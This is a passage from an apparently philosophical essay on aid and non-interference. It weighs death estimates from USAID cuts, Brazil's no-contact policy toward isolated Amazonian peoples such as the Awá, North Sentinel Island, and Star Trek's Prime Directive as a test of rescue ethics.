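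By 2026 other countries were not filling the gap, as Fatema Sumar of Harvard's Center for International Development said in GBH's *A year after USAID cuts* (2026), though some had assumed they would partly fill it. Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands had announced aid cuts of between a quarter and two-fifths.

The best-known forecast of the consequences appeared in the medical journal *The Lancet*. Cavalcanti, de Sales and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions*, reached it in three steps:

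1. They sorted 133 countries, year by year from 2001 to 2021, into four bands according to USAID spending per person, from under $2 to over $7.
2. They compared death rates in the same country at different levels of funding, adjusting for such things as income, clean water and health spending. In the highest band, overall mortality was 15 per cent lower than in the lowest, and mortality among children under five was 32 per cent lower. They calculated that USAID had prevented nearly 92 million deaths.
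3. They projected deaths to 2030 twice, once with funding at its 2023 level and once with the 83 per cent cut followed by no funding at all. The difference was about 14 million deaths, including 4.5 million young children, with an uncertainty range of 8.5 million to 19.7 million.

As a check, the team looked at deaths from injuries, which USAID's programmes should hardly affect, and found no significant link. They cautioned that their design could not prove cause and effect or separate the effects of individual programmes.

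### Why 14 million is probably too high

Aaron Brown, who teaches at New York University, told The College Fix (*NYU professor challenges patently absurd claim USAID cuts will kill 14 million*) that the study credits USAID with the whole fall in world mortality from 2001 to 2021 and with saving another 13 million lives. That is possible, because untreated HIV could have pushed death rates up, but it leaves very little credit for economic growth or for what poor countries' own governments did.

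The study's HIV figure raises a similar doubt. Cavalcanti and colleagues credit USAID with preventing 25.5 million HIV deaths by 2021. But they also cite an estimate that PEPFAR, the entire American programme against HIV, had saved about 25 million lives by 2024, and USAID carried out only about 60 per cent of PEPFAR's direct assistance in 2023. Countries that received a lot of aid from USAID often received a lot from other donors too, so the study probably credits USAID with some of the other donors' work.

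The blog post *I tried reproducing that Lancet study about USAID cuts* describes an attempt to reproduce the study's main result without its control variables. In the simplest version, more USAID money was still associated with fewer deaths. The association lost statistical significance when the blogger sorted countries into bands separately for each year, or used a different statistical model. A reader objected that dropping all the controls makes a real effect harder to detect. The blogger replied that aid may itself change some of the controls, such as health spending, in which case including them distorts the result. Both points are sound, so this partial test shows that the estimate is sensitive to technical choices but does not refute it.

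The forecast also depends on the assumed size and speed of the cuts. According to Asterisk's *Forecast Series*, the government restored some funding after early forecasters had expected aid to fall almost to zero. A later study of cuts by all donors, described in CIDRAP's *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030*, projected 9.4 million deaths by 2030 on current trends and 22.6 million if the cuts became severe. The 9.4 million figure is lower than the earlier estimate for USAID alone, largely because the later study assumed a gradual decline.

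Charles Kenny and Justin Sandefur of the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, based their estimates on actual government spending. Their *Update on Lives Lost from USAID Cuts* (2025) puts the loss at 500,000 to 1 million lives from the fall in spending, or 670,000 to 1.6 million from the fall in new commitments. Even someone who thinks the *Lancet* figure is several times too high should expect millions of deaths by 2030 if the cuts last.

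### What researchers have measured

All these figures come from models. Devex's *Aid cuts could lead to millions of deaths by decade's end* reports another modelled estimate, by Brooke Nichols of Boston University, that more than 787,000 people had already died. Secretary of State Marco Rubio dismissed such models as fake and said nobody had died because of the cuts.

In December 2026, NPR's *It's the first study to gauge what actually happened with HIV deaths* reported on a study based on records of actual deaths in Zambia. A year after the cuts, deaths among people receiving HIV treatment in the regions that USAID had supported were up by 26 per cent, or 625 people. This is strong evidence against Rubio's claim, but it covers one disease in one country, so it cannot confirm any of the worldwide totals.

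Malaria figures are harder to interpret. The WHO estimated 634,000 malaria deaths in 2025 (allAfrica, 2026), compared with 610,000 for 2024 in the previous year's report. This rise was much smaller than the 107,000 extra deaths that an early warning had linked to a year's disruption of the American malaria programme. *Malaria gains under pressure as disease changes and progress slows* (WHO, 2026) lists conflict, extreme weather and biological threats as causes for concern alongside the shortage of money.

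Some services held up better than many people had feared. Countries supported by the Global Fund, which finances work against HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, put over a million more people on HIV treatment, according to Cullinan's *Despite Funding Cuts, Global Fund Sustains Progress Against HIV, TB And Malaria* (2026). The Global Fund's *Global Fund Report Shows Countries Fought to Protect Essential Health Services* (2026) gives much of the credit to national and community leadership. This only partly supports Deaton's hope that governments will do more when donors do less, because the Global Fund's money is also aid. It is also consistent with the Zambian result, since the total number of patients can grow while others die because their clinic has closed.

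There may never be a full count of deaths from the cuts. Jeremy Konyndyk, the president of Refugees International, pointed out in Madison365's *One year on from dismantling of USAID* that many of the clinics that used to record deaths have closed.

### Depending on help that can stop

The Zambian patients had come to depend on treatment that a foreign government could end within weeks. Most of them would have died years earlier without the drugs, so their dependence is a poor argument against providing HIV treatment, though dependence is sometimes a reason not to give other kinds of help. It is a much better argument for taking care over how the treatment is ended.

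A swimmer with no duty to attempt a dangerous rescue still may not tow somebody halfway to shore and then let go, because that person may have turned down other help or may now be further from safety. Similarly, a donor that puts people on lifelong treatment discourages their government and other donors from building their own service, and so takes on a duty it might not have had before. American voters were entitled to elect a government that wanted to spend less abroad. That government could have honoured their choice by transferring the clinics, drug supplies and patient records over several years, on a published timetable.

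Such a duty need not make donors afraid to start if they are clear from the outset about what they are promising. GiveDirectly told households in Siaya that the payments would end after eight months, so they could plan for it. Patients cannot plan for the end of HIV treatment in the same way, so a donor that offers it should either commit to providing it for as long as they need it or arrange at the start for someone else to take over.

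## Isolated peoples of the Amazon and the policy of no contact

In the Amazon, governments have to decide whether to help peoples who avoid outsiders. These peoples have no vaccines or antibiotics, and many of them would probably die if strangers brought them measles or influenza. *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025), a survey by the campaigning organisation Survival International, counts at least 196 isolated groups in ten countries, 124 of them in Brazil. Most, if not all, know of the outside world. They hear chainsaws and see aircraft, and some descend from people who fled slave raids during the rubber boom around 1900.

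### Why Brazil stopped arranging contact

For most of the twentieth century, Brazil sent expeditions to make peace with isolated peoples before settlers reached them. The expeditions hung axes, machetes and pots from trees and waited, sometimes for years, until people took the gifts and came out to talk. Many of the leaders wanted to protect the people they were looking for. They reasoned that settlers would arrive anyway, so it was better for the government to get there first.

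Expeditions to contact isolated peoples often ended in disaster. The Panará of central Brazil accepted contact in 1973, while the government was building a road through their land. Influenza and other diseases killed most of them within two years, and the government moved the last 79 to a distant Indigenous park. In 1987 Sydney Possuelo and other veterans of such expeditions persuaded Funai, the federal agency for Indigenous affairs, to stop seeking contact. Survival International's *A Dangerous Controversy* attributes the change to the deaths that earlier missions had caused.

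Funai now protects the land instead, in four steps:

1. Field teams look for footprints, abandoned camps and gardens, on foot and from the air, until they can show that a group exists and roughly where it lives. They do not approach it.
2. Funai bars outsiders from the area, first by a temporary order and later, if the government agrees, by having it recognised as Indigenous territory.
3. Staff at posts on rivers and tracks turn away loggers, miners, hunters and missionaries, and call in the police.
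4. If the group itself seeks contact, or faces a disaster it cannot escape, Funai and the Indigenous health service go in with interpreters and medical staff.

The first step matters because people who want the land often deny that anybody lives there. *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America* (Hamilton, Walker and Kesler, 2014) notes that the Brazilian government had published 23 confirmed locations of isolated groups and 47 possible ones.

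Funai's treatment of one man shows how the policy can work. In the 1990s its staff found him living alone in the state of Rondônia, the last survivor of a people whom ranchers had apparently killed. He avoided every approach, and in 2005 he wounded a Funai worker with an arrow. Funai stopped trying to meet him and helped him from a distance, keeping ranchers out of about 8,000 hectares of forest around him and leaving tools and seeds where he could find them. He died in his hammock in 2022.

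### The Awá at Tawari

The Awá are hunter-gatherers in the state of Maranhão, on the eastern edge of the Amazon. Many live in settled villages, but Survival has estimated that about 100 remain isolated. On 16 November 2026 around twenty of the isolated Awá approached a government control post near Tawari, a village in the Arariboia territory, which they share with another Indigenous people, the Guajajara. Guajajara villagers filmed adults and children among the trees, some of them carrying bows and arrows.

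Accounts of what happened next differ slightly. ABC News' *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous people in Brazil raises concerns over safety* (2026) reports that, according to Survival, the Awá asked a government team for yams and took them back into the forest. Oropeza (2026), in *Quem são os awá, grupo indígena isolado que fez contato*, also cites Survival but reports that the Guajajara offered them yams. The Brazilian Report's *Isolated Awá leave the forest, testing Brazil's no-contact policy* (2026) describes villagers filming them as they accepted food. Asking for food would show that the Awá had chosen to deal with outsiders, at least for a moment, whereas accepting an offer is weaker evidence of that choice.

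By the next day the government had set up a "situation room", a team to coordinate its response, and health workers had joined Funai's staff in the area, mainly to prevent an outbreak. *Indígenas isolados se aproximam de aldeia e governo fica em alerta* (Ferreira, 2026) quotes an official note explaining that the policy aims to let isolated peoples stay isolated if they choose to, not to promote relations with them. The Ministry of Indigenous Peoples added that one brief encounter does not mean a group has given up its isolation. Officials had followed much the same procedure two years earlier in the western state of Acre, when signs of another isolated people, the Mashco Piro, appeared near a village (A Gazeta do Acre, *Funai monitora isolados em terra indígena no Acre*, 2024).

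The ministry is right that asking for yams is not asking for a school or a clinic, but any close contact carries a risk of infection. Servindi's *Avistan indígenas Awá-Guajá en aislamiento* (2026) mentions a brief sighting the day before the encounter, and Rao's *Uncontacted Indigenous tribe makes a rare request for food* (2026) reports that members of the group kept appearing in the following days. If the visits become regular, the Awá will need vaccines, and the health workers should offer them even if officials still call the group isolated.

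Nobody outside the group knows why they came. Sarah Shenker, who heads Survival's work in Brazil, blames the illegal loggers and hunters who have invaded Arariboia for decades. This is plausible, but hunger, curiosity or a wish to trade could also explain the visit.

Oropeza describes an earlier case in which loggers surrounded two Awá sisters, Amakaria and Jakarewyj, and Jakarewyj's son Irahoa, who had been living in isolation. Awá from a settled village found them and warned them that the loggers would kill them if they stayed. The three went to the village. They had influenza and tuberculosis and were too weak to hunt. They agreed to leave the forest only because staying had become so dangerous, but the villagers were still right to take them in.

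### What contact did to Amazonian peoples

Walker and colleagues searched ethnographic records and news reports for epidemics in the Amazon. They found 117, which struck 59 societies between 1875 and 2008 and killed more than 11,000 people. Measles, influenza and malaria accounted for three-quarters of the epidemics. In the median epidemic, 32 people died out of a population of 180. On average an epidemic killed a quarter of the population within a year, and the worst killed 97 per cent.

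Small, scattered groups suffer so badly partly because measles cannot survive among them for long. It infects nearly everyone, runs out of people to infect and disappears. By the time it returns, most of the people who became immune have died of other causes. People of all ages then fall ill together, which can leave nobody to hunt, fetch water or feed babies.

The researchers fitted a statistical model to separate the effect of the calendar year from that of the time since a society's first peaceful contact. Death rates fell with both. The model estimated mortality at 24 per cent a year for a contact in 1963 and predicted 10 per cent for one in 2015. The four recorded epidemics since 2000 each killed less than 5 per cent.

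The danger may not have fallen so far. The most recent first contact in the data took place in 1987, so the figure for 2015 extrapolates the trend 28 years beyond it. Two of the four recent epidemics were probably hepatitis A, which seldom kills. The researchers also left out some missionary contacts that caused many deaths, including one with the Ayoreo in 2008, because they were poorly documented. Even if the death rate is 10 per cent, no health service would get permission for a treatment that killed that share of the healthy people who received it.

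Hamilton and colleagues studied population change over a longer period, using censuses of Brazil's 238 contacted Indigenous societies. For 22 of these, they had estimates made on average 45 years before peaceful contact, when the populations were about five and a half times as large as they were at contact. Most of the loss therefore happened while the groups were still avoiding or fighting outsiders, so isolation has not been safe either.

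After contact, the 24 societies with good records shrank by a further 43 per cent on average, reaching their lowest numbers about nine years later. Most then grew again, typically by around 4 per cent a year, which is among the fastest rates recorded in any human population. But these censuses can't be used to estimate how likely recovery was, because they could include only societies that survived, and about three-quarters of Brazil's Indigenous societies have died out since Europeans arrived.

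The team also simulated the century after contact for groups of different sizes. A group of two almost always died out, and a group of more than 500 almost never did.

### Contacts with and without lasting medical care

Kim Hill, an anthropologist who worked on the epidemic study, was present within weeks of several first contacts. He concluded that medical staff can cut deaths almost to zero if they treat people around the clock, feed them while they are sick, and stay. His examples are:

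| People and year | Care | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Ache band, Paraguay, 1978 | Missionaries and anthropologists gave antibiotics and food | 1 of 25 |
| Puerto Barra Ache, Paraguay, 1979 | One missionary family stayed permanently | 0 of 35 |
| Another Ache community, 1975 | Missionaries gave care for a year, then went on holiday | "many" |
| Yora, Peru, 1980s | Missionaries gave care for up to six months, then went on leave | Dozens within weeks |

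These are a participant's recollections of a handful of small groups. The groups also differed in other ways, and doctors did not assign care at random. But the deaths came soon after the carers left, so the care had probably been keeping people alive. Like a donor who starts HIV treatment, a team that makes first contact creates a need that lasts much longer than most budgets.

A more recent case supports Hill. In June 2014 about forty Txapanawa approached outsiders themselves. They had moved from Peru into Brazil, probably to escape drug traffickers. Some caught respiratory infections, but the Brazilian government described the encounter as the first contact in which nobody had died.

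### Walker and Hill's case for controlled contact

In June 2015 Hill and Robert Walker, the lead researcher on the epidemic study, published an editorial in the journal *Science*. They argued that governments should plan contact with isolated peoples instead of leaving them alone. ASU News' *Controlled contact key to protecting isolated tribes* summarises their reasoning, which has three steps:

1. Loggers, miners and drug smugglers are entering isolated peoples' land, so sooner or later all of these peoples will have contact with somebody.
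2. An accidental contact exposes them to disease and violence with no doctor present.
3. A planned contact, with medical staff and interpreters who stay for at least a year, kills far fewer people.

They concluded that the policy of leaving isolated peoples alone is unethical, because it leaves the first meeting to chance.

Walker, Kesler and Hill (2016) refined the proposal in *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?* They recommend contact only when a group's population is not growing and a government can organise the contact well. If the group is growing, they would monitor it by satellite and otherwise leave it alone. If it is not growing but the government would handle contact badly, they would protect the land better and work on the plan for contact.

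They also claim that the people they interviewed after contact agreed unanimously that they had stayed isolated mostly out of fear of "extermination and slavery". They add that these people had wanted machetes and axes all along. If that is true of most isolated peoples, they stay isolated less because they prefer their own way of life than because they think outsiders are dangerous, and a well-behaved medical team might change their minds.

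Other people who left isolation have described it differently. Wamaxuá Awá, quoted at the front of Survival's 2025 survey, says he had a good life in the forest and would tell the isolated Awá, "There's nothing in the outside for you!" The interviews also cannot include anyone who died in the epidemics after contact. Fear was a good reason for staying away when outsiders were killing people, as they still are in parts of the Amazon.

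### The replies

Conrad Feather of the Forest Peoples Programme, a British organisation, replied to the editorial in *Science* two months later with *Isolated tribes* (Feather, 2015). He thought it implausible that a contact could go entirely to plan, and argued that governments, loggers and oil companies that wanted the land would take over any programme of controlled contact. Peru already claimed to leave isolated peoples alone, yet it had opened about a third of the Yora's protected area to gas extraction. Feather asked what such a government would do if experts told it that contact was good for people.

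Walker and Hill's first premise, that contact is inevitable, is the weakest. Land invasions continue because governments do not stop them, and a plan for controlled contact relies on the same governments to pay doctors in remote forest for years or even decades. A government able to do that could probably also do much more to keep loggers out. Walker and Hill could reply that a dozen medical workers cost less than policing thousands of square kilometres, but they also want the land protected after contact, so governments would still have to pay for policing.

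The anthropologist John Bodley, whose letter appeared beside Feather's, defended policies based on the rights of isolated peoples. He wrote that "realists" have maintained since the nineteenth century that tribal peoples could not survive on their own. In his view, their policies accept the degradation of the Amazon as inevitable, and that degradation forces some isolated groups to look for food outside their reserves. He added that even isolated peoples who survived contact could end up among the world's poor.

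Survival argues in *A Dangerous Controversy* that the editorial helps people who want to steal Indigenous land, and that isolated peoples thrive where governments protect their land. Survival's claim that outside contact is "always fatal" is false if Hill's account of Puerto Barra is accurate. Hill's belief that well-designed contact can be safe has better support, but only from a few small groups, and he knows how quickly things went wrong when the missionaries left.

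Many Indigenous people also objected. Olímpio Guajajara, whose people share Arariboia with the isolated Awá, said they would not allow controlled contact because it would be "another genocide". Neighbours have more standing than foreign anthropologists because they know the forest and bear some of the consequences, but they cannot speak for the Awá either. Neighbours also disagree among themselves. Walker, Kesler and Hill describe two contacted Indigenous peoples near the Peruvian border who favour contact because they fear raids by the isolated group living between them.

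### Whether isolated peoples are dying out

The case for planned contact is much stronger if isolated groups are about to disappear. Walker, Kesler and Hill tested whether they are, using satellite images of the gardens that eight isolated groups had cleared in the forest over the previous 10 to 14 years. They estimated each group's population at about nine people per hectare cleared. One group had about 400 people and was growing. The other seven had fewer than 120 each and showed no substantial growth, and the researchers classed all seven as critically endangered.

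The images support a weaker conclusion. A group whose gardens stay the same size for over a decade may be holding steady, and Hamilton and colleagues found that groups of around 100 can survive. The researchers thought that few people had moved out of view, but they described a Yanomami village that had stood empty since late 2014 as perhaps already extinct, and in 2016 a Funai flight found what appeared to be the same group, about 100 people, living elsewhere in the forest. The method also cannot count the isolated Awá or the Mashco Piro, who hunt and gather and clear no gardens.

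Survival's 2025 survey forecasts that almost half of the 196 groups could disappear within ten years. It identifies logging as a threat to nearly 65 per cent of them, mining to more than 40 per cent and drug gangs to more than 30 per cent. These figures show where outsiders are operating, but predicting when a group will disappear also requires evidence of how quickly it is losing people, which nobody has for most of them. The summary's wording also shifts, from saying that these groups "could" vanish to saying that more than ninety "will" unless the activity stops. It makes more sense to treat the forecast as a warning about which groups are in danger than as a prediction of how many will be gone by 2035.

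Survival and Walker's team agree that many groups are in danger, mainly because of outsiders on their land. Walker's team would make contact with the groups, while Survival would remove the outsiders.

### Refusing a medicine one has never heard of

Many isolated peoples leave crossed spears or traps on their paths, and some shoot arrows at anyone who comes closer. These are clear signs that outsiders are unwelcome, but they do not show whether the people would refuse a measles vaccine, which they do not know exists. Unlike Mohan Singh, who had heard the smallpox vaccinators' case many times, the Awá in the forest have probably never heard the case for vaccination.

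A soft paternalist would therefore want to inform them, as Mill would have someone warn the man at the damaged bridge. But a team that walks into a camp to explain measles may bring influenza with it, exposing the people to that risk before they can refuse it. An interpreter would also need weeks or months to explain vaccines to people who have no reason to trust a stranger with a needle.

Isolated peoples do know a good deal about the outsiders they refuse to meet. Some of them or their parents have seen outsiders shoot people, and some have seen relatives fall ill after meeting outsiders. Contact has killed a great many people in their position, so keeping away is a good policy even though they have never heard of a virus. But they don't know that some outsiders could now protect them from the diseases outsiders bring.

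Survival argues that because isolated peoples cannot consent to anything, outsiders may do nothing on their land. This is sound for mines and roads, but applied to medicine it would treat people who have never had a choice as if they had made one. An outsider who hides the existence of vaccines to preserve a way of life is much more open to the charge of paternalism than one who stays silent because contact might kill people.

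Outsiders can sometimes talk with isolated peoples more safely from a distance. In Peru, the Yine have talked across a river with the Mashco Piro, whose language is close to theirs. Speakers of a related language could tell an isolated group, over several years, that there are healers who can prevent the coughing sickness and that anyone who wants them can come to a certain beach. This would not meet a hospital's standard of informed consent, but it would let the isolated people ask questions and approach when they chose, with much less risk than a visit.

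### Who speaks for the children

Adults who avoid outsiders also make that choice for their children, many of whom die from illnesses that a clinic could treat. Hamilton and colleagues based their simulation on average death rates from small-scale societies, which imply that about 18 per cent of babies die in their first year and more than 40 per cent of children die before fifteen.

These ordinary deaths are a stronger argument for contact than the risk of extinction, and Walker and Hill give that argument little attention. Suppose contact killed ten people in a group of 100, and good medical care then reduced child deaths to the level of a Brazilian town. With about four births a year, the care would save one or two children a year, and after a decade it would have saved more people than contact killed. Anyone who accepts Singer's principle has to take this calculation seriously.

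But it depends on the care lasting, and the record of care for contacted peoples is poor. The Yanomami of northern Brazil have dealt with outsiders for decades and have a legal right to health care. Between 2019 and 2022, while illegal gold miners overran their territory, about 570 Yanomami children under five reportedly died of preventable causes. Until Brazil can look after the children it already reaches, it has no good reason to expect to do better for the children of the Awá.

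The risk would also fall first on the people the argument is meant to help, since most epidemics kill mainly infants and the old. A court that orders a blood transfusion against the parents' wishes acts for a particular child with a known illness, and the transfusion does not endanger the child's siblings. A contact team would be acting for children it had never seen, and might orphan some of them.

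The parents' authority still has limits. If an isolated family brings a sick child to a control post, the child has as strong a claim to treatment as any other child, and staff should not send it back untreated to keep the group isolated. A woman or young man who wants to leave the group should also be able to. Control posts with doctors on call make both possible without anyone going into the forest to look for them.

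### North Sentinel Island

The Sentinelese, who live on a small island in India's Andaman archipelago, have refused contact more plainly than almost anyone. In 1880 a British officer, Maurice Portman, took an elderly couple and four children from the island. The couple soon fell ill and died, and he sent the children back with presents. From 1967 Indian officials occasionally visited and left coconuts. The islanders sometimes accepted them, and in 1991 they took them from the visitors' hands. India later ended the visits, and it forbids anyone to approach the island.

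In November 2018 John Allen Chau, an American missionary, landed illegally on North Sentinel Island to convert the islanders, and they killed him. Survival says that Hill's remark that no groups want to live isolated forever was used to justify the attempt. Hill had argued for contact with doctors and a long stay, whereas Chau went alone. Las Casas had feared that violent men would use Sepúlveda's doctrine as an excuse, and Hill's case shows that people can also take up a doctrine of peaceful contact and ignore its conditions.

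Chau believed that the islanders faced something worse than death without the Gospel, so for him the landing was an attempt at rescue. This is a reason to be careful with rescue arguments in general. He could not ask the islanders whether they shared his belief, and any illness he carried could have killed them before he had learnt enough of their language to explain that belief.

Non-interference is easier on the island than elsewhere because the sea keeps most people away, the island has little that companies want, and a coastguard patrol can watch the whole shore. The Awá in Arariboia have no such barrier, so a government that does nothing leaves them exposed to loggers.

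### Keeping intruders out

States can provide most of what isolated peoples need from them without making contact. Feather's letter asks governments to ban logging and mining on isolated peoples' land, guard it, improve the health of nearby communities, and have emergency doctors ready in case a group makes contact. During the coronavirus pandemic, the Brazilian Indigenous federation Coiab and the observatory OPI asked Funai for similar measures, including a sanitary cordon around an isolated group, as Brasil de Fato reported. Diseases can reach isolated people through a chain of neighbouring villages, so vaccinating the neighbours protects isolated people too, without anyone having to meet them.

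Guarding the land can also be justified on a weaker moral premise than medical aid. Most intruders are citizens of the state that ought to stop them, or work for companies it licenses. Even someone who denies any duty to help strangers can accept that a government must not let its own people rob and kill them. Pogge's distinction between helping the poor and ceasing to harm them applies more clearly here than to world trade, because the harm is easier to trace.

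Peru's treatment of the Mashco Piro fails this minimal test. They number about 750 and may be the largest isolated people in the world. The reserve Peru created for them in the Madre de Dios region in 2002 leaves out part of the forest they use, where the government granted logging concessions. Heath (2026), in *Peruvian government blocks proposal to protect uncontacted Indigenous people’s territory*, reports that in November 2026 the government rejected a proposal to protect more of their land. It was the third time the responsible commission had refused to reserve land for isolated peoples. In August 2025, a logging company had built an illegal bridge in Mashco Piro territory to take bulldozers further in.

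FENAMAD, the federation that represents Indigenous communities in Madre de Dios, responded that the survival of isolated peoples must come before economic interests. Ending the concessions would cost the companies and their workers money, and the state could fairly compensate those who had obeyed the law. But it would avoid the difficulties that make contact hard to justify, since the state would not have to send doctors into the forest, overrule parents or guess what the Mashco Piro think about vaccines.

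Brazil has better rules but does not enforce them reliably. In Arariboia, Guajajara volunteers who call themselves forest guardians patrol the territory and confront loggers. In 2019, gunmen killed one of the guardians, Paulo Paulino Guajajara. UN human rights experts spent ten days in Brazil in June 2026 and promised recommendations on protecting isolated peoples' land, according to the Brazilian organisation CTI (2026). Because the guardians are already doing part of the state's job, the state owes them at least pay, radios and police who come when they call.

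## The Prime Directive and Hard to Be a God

Brazil's policy of leaving isolated peoples alone lets officials step in if a group seeks contact or faces a disaster it cannot escape. In *Star Trek*, the American science-fiction series that began in 1966, starship crews swear to obey a stricter rule, the Prime Directive, which forbids them to interfere with less advanced civilisations. On its strictest reading, crews may not interfere even to save a civilisation from extinction. A story is not evidence of what interference would really do, because its writers decide the outcome, but it can test a principle, as Singer's pond does, by stipulating facts that are seldom so clear in real life. For example, the writers can make it certain that the helpers want nothing for themselves and that a whole people will die without their help.

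### The rule and its origin

The crews belong to Starfleet, which explores space for the United Federation of Planets, an alliance that includes Earth. Memory Alpha's *Prime Directive*, an article in a fan-written encyclopedia, reproduces a text of the rule shown on screen in a later series. Crews visiting a less advanced civilisation must not reveal who they are, mention space or other worlds, or interfere with its social, cultural or technological development. The ban on contact usually lasts until the civilisation is about to achieve warp drive, the series' name for faster-than-light travel. Crews may then introduce themselves, but they must still stay out of its internal affairs.

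The rule first appeared on 9 February 1967, in the episode "The Return of the Archons". Varoufakis (2021), in *Star Trek versus Imperialist Doctrine*, notes that American aircraft had bombed Haiphong harbour hours earlier, and reads the rule as a deliberate criticism of the Vietnam War. The idea is older than the war, however. According to Wikipedia's *Prime Directive*, an advanced race in Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* (1937) hides from younger worlds "lest they should lose their independence of mind". The phrase "prime directive" once meant almost the opposite of non-interference. SF Encyclopedia's *Prime Directive* traces it to a 1947 story by Jack Williamson in which robots put guarding people from harm above everything else, including obeying them.

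The crew breaks the rule in the episode that introduced it. Captain Kirk finds a planet that a computer has controlled for 6,000 years. He says the directive protects only "a living, growing culture", talks the computer into destroying itself, and leaves a team behind to help the inhabitants rebuild. This exception is dangerously broad. Many defenders of the British Empire thought India had stopped developing, so they could have used it too.

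### Two arguments for never interfering

Captain Picard, the hero of the 1980s series, gives the best-known defence of the directive. History has proved, he says, that when humans interfere with a less developed civilisation, however good their intentions, "the results are invariably disastrous". Imperial & Global Forum's *J. S. Mill, the Prime Directive, and the Theory of Moral Intervention* contrasts this with Mill's belief that Britain had a duty to civilise such societies. Picard's argument from history has three premises:

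1. Interference by more advanced societies has always ended badly, even when they meant well.
2. Future interference will turn out the same way.
3. Nobody should do something that will predictably end badly.

The directive's references to natural development suggest another argument, from independence:

1. A people has a claim to develop on its own terms, working out its own beliefs, institutions and inventions.
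2. Contact with a far more advanced society would take that development out of its hands, even if the newcomers were kind.
3. This claim outweighs any good that the newcomers could do.

Either argument, if sound, would rule out all interference. The argument from independence would do so even if past interference had gone well.

### Two planets about to die

In "Pen Pals" (1989), the android officer Data picks up a radio message from a girl, Sarjenka, asking whether anybody is out there. He answers, and they talk for eight weeks. Earthquakes are about to destroy her planet, as they have destroyed others nearby. Memory Alpha's *Pen Pals* records the officers' debate about whether to help. Worf, the security chief, calls the directive absolute. Pulaski, the doctor, finds that attitude "callous, and even a little cowardly". Riker, the second in command, suggests that a cosmic plan may have fated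 these people to die, and Troi, the ship's counsellor, replies that the ship's arrival could be part of the plan too. Her reply is decisive, because an appeal to fate supports whatever the crew does.

Picard orders Data to break off contact, but changes his mind when Data plays a message in which Sarjenka begs for help: "Your whisper from the dark has now become a plea". The ship stabilises the planet from orbit without its people knowing, and Pulaski erases Sarjenka's memory of the crew.

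Picard is harsher in "Homeward" (1994). The planet Boraal II will lose its atmosphere within 38 hours. Nikolai Rozhenko, a human who has been secretly studying the inhabitants, wants to save one village, and Picard refuses. Rozhenko beams the villagers aboard anyway, into a room that simulates their caves. He persuades them that they are walking to a new home while the ship carries them to another planet. The village chronicler, Vorin, finds the door and learns the truth. He cannot bear to tell the others or to keep the secret, and he kills himself.

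The argument from independence fails in both episodes. A people's claim to shape its own future gives outsiders a reason not to take that future away, but here the earthquakes and the loss of the atmosphere would take it away completely. Letting the Boraalans die does not protect their ability to shape their future. Rozhenko makes this point when he says the directive exists to let cultures survive and grow. Sarjenka's people did not have to give up any independence to be saved, since nobody on the planet knew the ship had come.

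The Boraalans could not refuse a rescue they had never heard of, so a defender could not fairly compare the crew to doctors who respect a patient's refusal of treatment. If the Boraalans had understood the danger and chosen to die on their own planet, the case would have been much harder, at least for the adults. Without any such choice, a rescuer can reasonably assume that people want their children to live.

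Vorin asks how his people can grow when everything that made them who they are has gone. Rescue could not prevent all of this loss, but the villagers kept their families, their language and most of their chronicles. Vorin's death is also a stronger argument against the secrecy than against the rescue, because the directive's ban on mentioning other worlds left him with a secret he could not bear.

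Picard helps Sarjenka because she asked, and this reason has some merit, since a request for help answers most of the charge of paternalism. But it is arbitrary to make rescue depend on a request. Sarjenka was a child who happened to own a transmitter, and she could not speak for her planet. The directive also forbids crews to reveal that anyone exists who could help, so it prevents most of the requests that Picard would honour.

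### Harm done and harm allowed

In "Homeward" the ship's doctor, Beverly Crusher, asks, "But aren't we interfering either way?" She says that if the crew does nothing, it has consciously decided to let the Boraalans die. Memory Alpha quotes the reviewer Keith DeCandido as saying that letting them die "amounts to the same thing" as killing them.

Many philosophers would disagree. Philippa Foot imagined rescuers driving to save five people from a rising tide. She thought they may leave behind one other person they have no time to save, but may not run over somebody trapped on the road, because the duty not to harm people is stronger than the duty to help them. If Foot is right, it is worse for Starfleet to cause harm by bungling an intervention than to fail to prevent the same harm from an earthquake.

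That supports a good deal of caution, but it doesn't justify Picard's refusal. Even a weaker duty to help applies when helping is easy and wrongs nobody. The distinction would have mattered if saving the Boraalans had meant giving them land that belonged to somebody else. Crusher does worry about how their arrival will affect their new planet's future, but nobody seems to live there. The rescuers also couldn't easily have made things worse for the Boraalans, who would otherwise all have died within 38 hours.

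### Not knowing what will follow

A more serious defence of Picard is that nobody can foresee the long-term consequences of intervening. In the debate over Sarjenka's planet, he says that what the crew does may profoundly affect the future, and Riker adds that only gods could see every outcome. Zack Handlen, who reviewed "Homeward" for the A.V. Club, thought staying aloof made the most sense for this reason. The Boraalans' descendants might start a terrible war, for example.

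If the crew rescues the Boraalans, they might one day cause a disaster, but they might also prevent one or discover something that saves other worlds. The crew has no more reason to expect the bad outcome than the good one, so these possibilities roughly cancel out, while the Boraalans' deaths are certain without a rescue. Anyone who thinks the risk of a bad outcome justifies letting them die would also have to leave Singer's drowning child in the pond, since that child might grow up to be a tyrant.

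Ignorance of the consequences matters more when there are particular reasons to expect both good and harm. The philosopher Hilary Greaves calls this complex cluelessness, as distinct from cases where the unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad. Modern engines might end a medieval kingdom's famines but also help it conquer its neighbours, and nobody knows how to weigh one against the other. So ignorance is a good reason for Starfleet to withhold technology, but a poor one for letting a planet lose its atmosphere.

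Picard also asks whether officers who would save millions from earthquakes would also save them from an epidemic, a war or slavery. He is right that his officers have no exact line to draw, but the cases differ in important ways. The crew could stop an earthquake without taking sides, whereas to end a war they would have to understand the quarrel, use force against some of the people and probably stay afterwards. In "A Private Little War" (1968), Kirk finds that the Klingons, the Federation's rivals, have armed one faction on a planet. He gives the other faction similar weapons and starts an arms race.

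### What the history of interference proves

Picard's claim that interference is "invariably" disastrous is false. The campaign that eradicated smallpox was interference by any ordinary standard, and it prevented tens of millions of deaths. A defender can instead claim that interference has usually ended badly, which is much easier to believe.

Even this weaker claim has little bearing on help that seeks neither profit nor rule, because most recorded interference sought one or both. Spanish colonists wanted labour, the East India Company wanted revenue, and Australia wanted phosphate, so the harm they did is weak evidence that disinterested help would fail. But visitors can spread disease whatever their motives, so even benevolent ones have to plan for it.

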